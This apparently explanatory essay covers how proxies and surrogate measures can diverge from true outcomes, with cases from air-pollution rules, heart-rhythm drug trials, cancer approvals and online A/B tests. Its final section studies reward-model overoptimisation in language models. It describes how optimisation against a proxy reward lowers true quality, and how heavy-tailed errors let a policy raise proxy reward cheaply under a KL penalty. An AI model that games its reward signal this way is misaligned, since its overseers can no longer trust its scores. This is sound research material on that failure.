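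To matter, the uncertainty also has to be large enough to change a decision. Under Biden, the EPA estimated that the tighter PM2.5 limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032, with as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. For a 20 percent cut in PM2.5 in Canada and the United States, the 2014 approach gives 20,000 avoided deaths and the 2018 approach gives 42,000, about twice as many. Even if the $77 were halved, the benefits would still far exceed the costs. Comparing the curves would not reveal an error they all share, such as one caused by a hidden difference between people in clean and polluted places. But at $77 per dollar, that error would have to account for almost the entire estimated effect for the costs to exceed the benefits.

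The limit remains in force. The EPA had asked a court to strike it down, but Jones (2026), in *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*, reports that the court upheld it in June 2026. Outside researchers have begun to supply estimates for other rules. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) examines the repeal of standards for cars and power plants. Two of its three authors also worked on the 2018 model. It estimates that the additional air pollution will cause about $780 billion in losses on top of the lost climate benefits.

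## Heart-rhythm drugs and deaths: when the treatment bypasses the proxy

Researchers who disagree about the PM2.5 curve mostly argue about its slope, and few doubt that cleaner air saves lives. In the 1980s, many doctors similarly expected fewer irregular heartbeats to mean fewer deaths after a heart attack. A large randomised trial then found that two drugs that removed the irregular beats more than doubled the death rate.

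### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle and leaves a scar. Electrical signals travel unevenly around the scar, which can make the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, contract too early. These premature beats are usually harmless, but a badly timed one can set off ventricular fibrillation, the disordered rhythm that the King County cardiac arrest patients had. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes premature beats as a risk factor for death after a heart attack. Irregular rhythms predicted death even after researchers allowed for how well the heart pumped, so they seemed to be more than a sign of a weak heart.

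Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress premature heartbeats. Earlier studies were too small to show whether this kept patients alive, according to Wiki Journal Club. After encouraging results from a pilot study, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a full trial of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* records that 27 clinical centres began recruiting in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400 patients. Participants had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review.

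Before randomising anyone, the doctors gave each patient a drug openly and adjusted the treatment to see whether it suppressed the premature beats. Only patients who responded entered the comparison between drug and placebo. This gave the proxy a very favourable test, because if the drugs failed to save lives, the reason could not be that they had been given to patients whose beats they didn't suppress.

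In April 1989 the trial's safety board looked at the results so far. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs. Echt and colleagues later published the final count, which covered an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
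|---|---|---|
| Irregular rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 percent on the drugs and 3.5 percent on placebo, a difference that NEJM Journal Watch called highly significant. Within ten months, the drugs had therefore killed about one in 21 of the patients who took them. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

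Echt and colleagues did not know how the drugs caused these deaths, but the drugs may have made rhythm disturbances and interrupted blood supply harder to survive. Patients in both groups had new heart attacks, fainting and other non-fatal problems about equally often. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a review of the drug's dangers, describes similar rates of rhythm disturbances and interrupted blood supply in the two groups, but more deaths from them among patients on the drugs. Eleven patients on a drug died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo.

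Selecting responders may also have hidden some of the harm, because patients who died while doctors were still adjusting their treatment never entered the comparison. A second trial of moricizine covered this early period. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. Among patients who continued for longer, the two groups did not differ clearly.

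### Splitting the effect in two

The drugs had a direct effect on survival, in addition to any effect through the premature beats. Suppose that patients with frequent premature beats have a 10 percent risk of dying within a year, and that removing the beats lowers it by 3 percentage points. Suppose also that the drug adds 6 points by disturbing the heart in another way. The change in risk is then

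$$\underbrace{-3}_{\text{through the proxy}} + \underbrace{6}_{\text{direct effect}} = +3,$$

so the risk rises to 13 percent. A link model built from untreated patients would predict 7 percent. It could be perfectly accurate for those patients, and more data on them would not reveal the problem, because none of them took the drug.

The trial measured only the total effect, an increase of 4.8 points over ten months, which different combinations of the two effects could produce. If removing the beats did no good, the direct effect was 4.8 points. If removing them would have prevented every death in the placebo group, the most it could do, the direct effect was the whole 8.3 points. The direct effect lies between these limits, unless removing the beats was itself harmful.

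Suppression also had little room to help. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports a one-year death rate of 3.9 percent in the placebo group, lower than in earlier studies of heart attack survivors. Even a drug that prevented every rhythm-related death would have saved only about 2 patients in 100 over the ten months. A modest direct harm is enough to outweigh such a small possible benefit through the proxy.

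The evidence of harm also comes from a limited group, heart attack survivors. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the trial's result to people with other heart conditions, without direct evidence about them. Doctors who assume that flecainide has the same direct effect in everyone are extrapolating, as earlier doctors did when they assumed that it had no direct effect.

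### Three routes to the surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and better levels of the surrogate go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed that this can happen only if at least one of three conditions holds.

- The treatment has a direct effect that works against its effect through the surrogate.
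- Something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome, as drought influenced both water temperature and fish.
- The treatment improves the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate matters to the outcome in others.

Confounding alone can reverse the sign. People with a lot of free time watch a streaming service more and keep their subscriptions longer. Suppose a new feature gets everyone to watch more than they enjoy, and the extra viewing makes some of them cancel. Across customers, viewing and loyalty still go together, although the feature increases viewing and reduces loyalty. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of such a reversal.

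Suppose premature beats are harmless in 900 of 1,000 patients and dangerous in the other 100. A drug that affects patients only through these beats stops them in 600 of the 900 but starts them in 50 of the 100. The number of patients with premature beats falls by 550, so the drug looks beneficial on average, but the number in danger rises by 50.

Neither of these routes explains the heart trial well. If premature beats had only been a sign of a scarred heart, suppressing them would have left the death rate unchanged, but it rose. Because the doctors randomised only people whose beats the drug had suppressed, the drug is unlikely to have increased the beats in many of them. The best remaining explanation is a direct effect of the drug.

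An analyst can sometimes rule the paradox out. Let higher values of the surrogate $x$ and the outcome $y$ be better, and let $z$ be 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones. In a randomised trial, the treatment's effect on the average outcome is

$$\sum_x p(x \mid z{=}1)\,\bigl\{E[y \mid x, z{=}1] - E[y \mid x, z{=}0]\bigr\} + \sum_x \bigl\{p(x \mid z{=}1) - p(x \mid z{=}0)\bigr\}\,E[y \mid x, z{=}0].$$

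The second sum can't be negative if the treatment shifts patients towards higher levels of the surrogate across the whole range, and if untreated patients with higher levels do better. An analyst can check both conditions with a short trial and a study of untreated patients. The first sum can't be negative if treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate level. Checking this requires outcomes for treated patients, which an analyst using a surrogate doesn't yet have.

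### Testing the condition within one trial

Prentice gave a way to check a surrogate in a trial that does record the outcome. His 1989 criteria require that the treatment affect the surrogate, that it affect the outcome, that the surrogate predict the outcome, and that the surrogacy condition hold. To test the last of these for a yes-or-no outcome such as death, an analyst can fit

$$\log\frac{P(\text{death})}{1-P(\text{death})} = a + b\,x + c\,z,$$

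where $x$ is now the number of premature beats and $z$ is 1 for patients on the drug. If the condition holds, $c$ is zero. In the heart trial, the drug group had fewer premature beats and more deaths. If more beats also meant more risk, so that $b$ was positive, then $c$ had to be positive too.

Even if the estimate of $c$ is close to zero, a small trial may be unable to rule out a direct effect large enough to matter. Estimating $c$ also requires treated and untreated patients with similar surrogate levels. If a drug suppresses the beats in almost everyone who takes it, few untreated patients will have similarly low counts, and the analyst has to rely on the shape of the fitted curve.

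The bigger difficulty is that the criteria require a treatment whose effect on the outcome is already known. Once a company has waited years to learn whether its drug prolongs life, it no longer needs a surrogate for that drug. It needs a surrogate for the next drug, which may have a different direct effect, and a trial of the old drug provides little evidence about that effect.

### Comparing effects across trials

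In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed using many trials at once. For each trial $i$, the analyst estimates the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $\alpha_i$, and its effect on the outcome, $\beta_i$, then fits a line through the pairs:

$$\beta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\beta_i$ that the line explains. If it is near 1, a treatment's effect on the outcome can be predicted from its effect on the surrogate. If $\gamma_0$ is far from zero, treatments that leave the surrogate unchanged still tend to change the outcome, so they share a direct effect. The error $\varepsilon_i$ includes anything specific to one treatment. Encainide and flecainide would fall far below such a line because they greatly improved the surrogate but increased deaths.

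A correlation across patients can reflect other differences between them, such as scar size. Each pair $(\alpha_i, \beta_i)$ comes from a randomised comparison, so these differences cancel out within each trial, except for chance imbalances.

Even when the trial-level $R^2$ is high, a company still needs to know how much its drug must improve the surrogate. Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse later proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which an analyst could confidently predict some benefit in the outcome. Suppose earlier trials show that every 10-point rise in the share of patients who respond to treatment adds 4 points to survival, and that predictions for a new trial have a margin of 6 points either way. A drug that raises the response rate by 10 points should add 4 points to survival, but the range runs from a loss of 2 to a gain of 10. At 15 points,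 the predicted gain is 6 and the range starts at zero, so the threshold is 15 points. If the surrogate were a worse predictor, the margin would be wider and the threshold higher.

Chance can also make a surrogate look better than it is. Online companies often face this problem because they run thousands of randomised experiments, known as A/B tests, with small effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. If one arm of an experiment happens to get more enthusiastic users, both its short-term and its long-term numbers rise. When analysts randomly reshuffle who received the treatment, so that no true effect remains, the estimated effects on the two measures still rise and fall together. One remedy is to split each experiment at random into two halves and take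 the effect on the surrogate from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other. Medical researchers usually have far fewer trials, so a few unusual ones can strongly influence the fitted line.

### Traces of cancer in bone marrow

Regulators recently had to decide whether to rely on this kind of evidence in multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. Newly diagnosed patients now typically live for 7 to 10 years, so a trial that measures survival takes a very long time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to grant many myeloma drugs early approval based on the response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrinks by a set amount. According to FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), recent treatments achieve responses in more than 90 percent of newly diagnosed patients. A better drug has little room to raise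 that rate, and detecting the improvement might require an impractically large trial.

Minimal residual disease, the small number of cancer cells that survive treatment, is a more sensitive surrogate. Laboratories can find one such cell among 100,000 normal ones. The FDA's measure is the share of all patients who have a complete response on the usual tests and no residual disease detected at this sensitivity.

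Patients who reach this state live longer without their cancer getting worse. That is only a correlation between patients, since people with a milder cancer may both clear it more easily and live longer. Several research groups and the FDA therefore pooled data from many trials to relate residual disease to progression-free survival, the time until the cancer worsens or the patient dies, and to overall survival. In April 2024 an advisory committee discussed these analyses and agreed unanimously that the FDA could use residual disease as a basis for accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug before showing that patients live longer or better.

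The FDA published draft guidance in January 2026 that limits this use. The agency found too little evidence to use residual disease for maintenance treatment, which is meant to keep a cancer from returning, or for smouldering myeloma, an early stage without symptoms. The pooled analyses left out CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's own modified immune cells, and the FDA says it doesn't know whether the results apply to them. This caution is sensible if direct effects differ between kinds of treatment, because a line fitted to drug trials doesn't measure how modified immune cells affect patients other than through residual disease.

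The guidance also addresses direct effects in approved uses. The FDA prefers randomised trials that continue after early approval to measure progression-free survival, and it wants every such trial to track overall survival, at least as a check on safety. If a drug cleared the cancer but killed patients in some other way, the survival data should eventually reveal it. Companies must justify the size of the improvement they expect in residual disease, taking the drug's toxicity into account. Craven (2026) reports in *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance* that respondents asked the FDA to provide more examples and consider extending the approach to other blood cancers.

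In August 2026 the FDA approved iberdomide, based on residual disease, for myeloma that has returned or resisted treatment. Bristol Myers Squibb, which makes the drug, calls this the first approval of its kind for such patients. In the trial, 85 of 207 patients (41 percent) on an iberdomide combination had a complete response with no detectable residual disease, compared with 44 of 213 (21 percent) on the comparison treatment. Researchers had followed the patients for a median of only 16 months and are still measuring progression-free survival.

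Iberdomide can cause serious and sometimes fatal infections, which a count of cancer cells doesn't include. This risk doesn't mean that the drug shortens lives, because the comparison treatment has its own dangers and clearing the cancer may prevent more deaths than the infections cause. But the improvement of 20 percentage points doesn't show whether patients live longer, and the company must still confirm the benefit to keep the approval. BioSpace's *BMS welcomes new multiple myeloma drug as generics batter current portfolio* gives the price as $29,500 for 28 days.

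### Combining several short-term outcomes

When a treatment works through several routes, measuring more of them means that less of its effect bypasses the proxies. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use this idea to predict effects that take years to appear, such as the effect of job training on later employment. Their method needs two sets of data. An experiment records who received the treatment and each participant's short-term outcomes. A second dataset, usually of other people, records the same short-term outcomes and the long-term one, but not the treatment.

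From the second dataset, the analyst estimates the average long-term outcome for people with given short-term outcomes $s$ and background characteristics $w$. This prediction is the surrogate index:

$$\mu(s, w) = E[y \mid s, w].$$

The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and takes the difference between the treated and untreated averages as the long-term effect. If the index is linear, this is the same as multiplying each short-term effect by its weight and adding the results. Suppose that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and that in older records each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.25 percentage points higher. The predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points.

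Three assumptions have to hold for the prediction to be right. First, the recorded characteristics must include everything that influences both the outcomes and who gets the treatment. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the short-term outcomes must together satisfy the surrogacy condition, given those characteristics. Third, people with the same short-term outcomes and characteristics must have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both datasets. Athey and colleagues call this third assumption comparability.

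Smaller classes could break the surrogacy condition by improving social skills that help people earn more but don't show up in test scores. Adding a measure of social skills to the index would help. Athey and colleagues also give an example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product and went on to buy it. A misleading advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest, so an index based only on clicks would predict too many sales. Including the time people spend on the seller's website should reduce the error, since most misled visitors will leave quickly.

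### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. An earlier randomised trial had followed participants for nine years, or 36 quarters. The programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points in Riverside, where 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in the control group. Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's later results and tried to predict them from its early ones. They built the index from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received training there.

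The obvious alternative is to assume that the average effect so far will continue. The table compares the two methods, in percentage points of employment.

| Quarters of data | Assuming the early effect continues | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters the index was close to the true effect, while the simple method was off by more than 5 points because the programme's benefit faded. The index was also close for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249.

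Athey and colleagues had the full results, so they could also test the assumptions, much as Prentice's criteria suggest. With only one quarter of data in the model, being in the programme still predicted 5.2 points of extra employment, almost exactly the amount the index missed. With six quarters, the remaining effect was 0.4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The comparability assumption did worse, because people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same background and the same record over the first six quarters, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The prediction could still be accurate because the index uses only the difference between the treated and untreated groups. The error cancels if everyone in Riverside does 1.1 points worse, but not if the gap is larger for people who found work early. Riverside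 urged participants to take any job, whereas the other sites put more emphasis on training, so early jobs in Riverside could easily have led to different careers.

The data constrain the effect only loosely without the model's assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, Athey and colleagues could only place the effect between a loss of 18.6 points and a gain of 12.4. Without assuming comparability, the range ran from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. The standard error of the index was 0.6 points, but it measures only sampling error and assumes the model is right. Sigerson and colleagues give the same warning about such indices at online companies, where a precise forecast that later fails can destroy trust in the method.

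The test was also easier than forecasting a new programme, because the six early quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average and the index therefore already included part of the outcome it was predicting. Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have predicted long-term results in several studies, so that researchers can choose one before the outcome is known.

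### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers many more experiments. The researchers used 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, in which 1,098 groups of users received some change, to test whether the first 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as the full 63. Their index used only early daily values of the long-term measure itself, and they estimated its weights either from the same users before the test or from a similar earlier test.

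Zhang and colleagues assumed that Netflix would launch any change with a statistically significant benefit. Under that rule, the 14-day index and the 63-day result led to the same decision about 95 percent of the time. Of the changes that qualified for launch on the index, 79 percent also qualified on the 63-day result, and none was significantly harmful at 63 days. The index detected 65 percent of all the changes that qualified on the 63-day result.

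The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because few changes qualify for launch. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 do. The index correctly identifies 65 of them, misses 35 and wrongly selects 17 others, so it agrees with the 63-day test 94.8 percent of the time. A rule that launched nothing would agree 90 percent of the time. Random error in the 63-day result may account for some of the index's disagreements.

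Missing a third of the good changes may be acceptable to a company that can run more tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53 percent more two-week tests to find as many improvements, and the shorter cycle could allow up to four times as many tests. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the new ideas are as good as the old ones. A regulator of heart drugs couldn't make the same trade, because the success of other drugs doesn't reduce the harm from one bad approval.

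Two months is also a short time to detect a surrogate paradox. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A comparison between day 14 and day 63 could have missed the reversal. Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare overall but more common in some cases, such as changes to content quality and prices. They acknowledged that companies run few long experiments and tend to stop the ones that are going badly, so there is little evidence for this.

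Even without a reversal, the choice of surrogate can matter a lot when a company uses it to decide whom to treat. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares rules for targeting a company's customers to increase the revenue they bring in over 18 months. A rule that maximised revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing. A surrogate index gave a good estimate of the long-term effect from one month of data.

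Participants in the workshop preferred to learn the link from past experiments, as Buyse and colleagues do with trials, because active users differ from inactive ones in many ways. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on non-experimental data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. Netflix has since built a new surrogate from the effects it measured in earlier experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company preferred it to the old one after comparing them on 123 past tests, and adopted it.

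A link learned from experiments still depends on which changes those experiments tried. Sigerson and colleagues warn against applying an index from notification experiments to changes in ranking. They also recount a participant's example of how a team might break the link by targeting the proxy. Suppose in past experiments, changes that brought more users back on day 7 also kept more of them active on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. More people would open the app on day 7, but the notification would give them no new reason to use it on day 60.

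## Language-model reward scores: measuring the link as optimisation increases

When a team optimises a proxy, someone has to keep measuring the objective to notice if the proxy stops tracking it. This relationship is unusually easy to study in language models, because researchers can generate thousands of answers to the same question, score each one, and compare the proxy with the objective as they optimise the proxy more strongly.

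The proxy here is the score from a reward model, a language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number instead of more text. To train one, developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which they prefer, and adjust the model until its scores predict those choices. In the usual formula, people prefer response A to response B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

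where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A lead of one point means that about 73 percent of people would choose A.

Developers use these scores to improve the responses of another language model. A model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible response, and the reference policy is its policy before optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the developers draw $n$ responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the model. In each of many rounds of reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

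### A large model in place of human judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true objective changes as optimisation against a proxy increases. Asking people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90,000 of these to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores. They set the reference policy's average score to zero.

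One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy selected these answers as $n$ rose.

| $n$ | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

As optimisation increases, the gold score for a single question fluctuates. Averaged over many questions, it rises smoothly, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

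### The fitted curves and their peaks

To put both methods on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised policy $\pi$ had moved from the reference policy $\pi_0$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical. A policy that always gives one particular response, to which the reference policy gave a probability of 1 in 100, has a divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6. For best-of-n, the researchers calculated it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes as an upper bound. They defined the distance $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and found that these curves fitted the gold score:

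$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ measures how strongly further optimisation lowers it.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$, where the gold score is $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$, where the gold score is $b\exp(a/b-1)$.

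Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for some proxy under best-of-n. The peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples.

| $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 15.99 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The first ten samples provide most of the possible gain. Developers who stop at 1,000 instead of 147 lose little quality but waste a lot of computing. With 24 million samples, they would do no better than by taking the first response.

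### Why the proxy score alone doesn't predict the gold score

An analyst could build a link model for this proxy from a few hundred ordinary responses, by recording the average gold score at each level of the proxy. Such a model can be accurate and still mislead. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank the reference policy's responses to a prompt by proxy score and write $Q(u)$ for the average true quality at percentile $u$, where $u$ runs from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the best of $n$ is then

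$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The factor $n\,u^{n-1}$ concentrates on the highest percentiles as $n$ grows. With 64 samples, the highest-scoring one comes from the top 1 percent of the score distribution almost half the time.

Suppose that every response between the 90th and 99th percentiles is correct and every other response is wrong, including those in the top 1 percent. The chance that the winner of $n$ samples is correct is then $0.99^n - 0.9^n$, which is 9 percent with one sample, 71 percent with 25, 37 percent with 100 and below 1 percent with 500. The link $Q(u)$ does not change as $n$ grows, but the winner moves into the part of the range where an ordinary sample has few observations.

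Reinforcement learning also changes the link between proxy and gold scores, because it can lead the model to write text that the reference policy would almost never produce. To keep the policy close to the reference policy, developers often penalise the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence between the two. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but left the gold score unchanged. Two policies with the same average proxy score can therefore have different gold scores, depending on how far each has moved from the reference policy. They also found that reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher.

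The surrogacy condition therefore fails for whole policies. A usable link model has to predict the gold score from the proxy score, the distance and the optimisation method.

### Larger proxies, more data and a prediction made in advance

With larger proxies, optimisation could go further before the gold score began to fall. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The gold score peaks when the square root of the KL divergence is $\exp(a/b-1)$, so a small fall in $b$ moves the peak much further out. With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

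More data also helped, though less regularly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. With the same proxy, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

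The best-of-n curve also passed a test outside its observed range. The researchers chose its form using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to 60,000, and the curve predicted the result well. Few of the link models in the earlier cases had such a test. But sixty times as many samples increase $d$ by only 30 percent, from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation was modest in terms of $d$. The reinforcement learning curve had no equivalent test, and it can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

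The exact formula may matter less than the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and used the language model GPT-4 to judge the results. The reinforcement learning curve fitted those results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well.

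### Heavy-tailed errors

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose proxy score is 4 points above average then has an expected gold score 2 points above average, so choosing a higher proxy score still gives a higher gold score on average.

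The fall can also happen because the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Gui and colleagues analysed best-of-n when true quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of it. As $n$ grows, the expected quality of the winner keeps rising towards the best possible if the errors are normal, and levels off if their tails fall exponentially. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it eventually returns to that of a random response, because an extreme score is then almost always due to a very large error. A stronger correlation between proxy and truth delays this decline but doesn't prevent it.

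Reinforcement learning can exploit heavy tails more cheaply, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove. Let $X$ be the proxy's error, averaging zero under the reference policy. Take all the responses with an error above some large value $t$ and raise their total probability to $c/t$, leaving the model's behaviour otherwise unchanged. The average proxy reward rises by about $c$ or more, and the policy moves by roughly

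$$\text{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)},$$

where $P(X>t)$ is the probability of such responses under the reference policy.

Suppose that $X$ has the heavy tail $P(X>t) = 1/t^3$ and that $c$ is 10. With $t$ = 1,000, the model gives responses with $X>t$ 1 percent of the time instead of once in a billion, and the KL divergence is only 0.15. With $t$ = 1,000,000, the divergence is 0.0003. In both cases the average proxy reward rises by at least 10, but at least 99 percent of responses are no better than before. A KL penalty hardly discourages this, because the divergence is so small. If the tail were exponential, with $P(X>t) = e^{-t}$, the same gain in proxy reward would require a divergence of about 10.

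Best-of-n can't do this, because it can't raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion response without drawing an enormous number of samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids this severe form of the problem for a class of heavy-tailed rewards whose tails are lighter than the $1/t^3$ tail in the example.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also checked whether two open reward models gave heavy-tailed distributions of scores, using random text and text written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed. They then searched for text that one of the models would score extremely highly. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1 percent of the time, its KL divergence from the reference policy would be more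 than 13, but it would gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, reinforcement learning should not cause a decline either. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors in Gao's experiment depended on quality. If a proxy scores good responses accurately but adds a lot of normally distributed noise to the scores of poor ones, the highest scores go to poor responses with large positive errors. In simulations of this kind by Gui and colleagues, a large enough $n$ made best-of-n worse than picking a response at random. A proxy can fail in this way and still do well on the usual tests. One whose results declined at high $n$ ranked up to 83 percent of pairs correctly.

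### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples.

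Their theory treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with a KL divergence of $K$ can then improve the average gold score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, a straight line in $d$, which agrees with the early part of Gao's curves. The $M$ comparisons in the training data set a second limit, because they can identify only so many good responses. Roughly, the best achievable gain is proportional to

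$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}.$$

The peak gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Returns diminish quickly in both cases. Under the square-root formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 40 percent.

The formula also suggests optimising until the KL divergence reaches $\log M$. Going further risks over-optimising, while stopping earlier wastes some of the data. Doubling the data therefore raises this target by about 0.7, which for best-of-n means roughly doubling $n$. Aouad and colleagues have not tested this rule with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

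### Choosing where to stop

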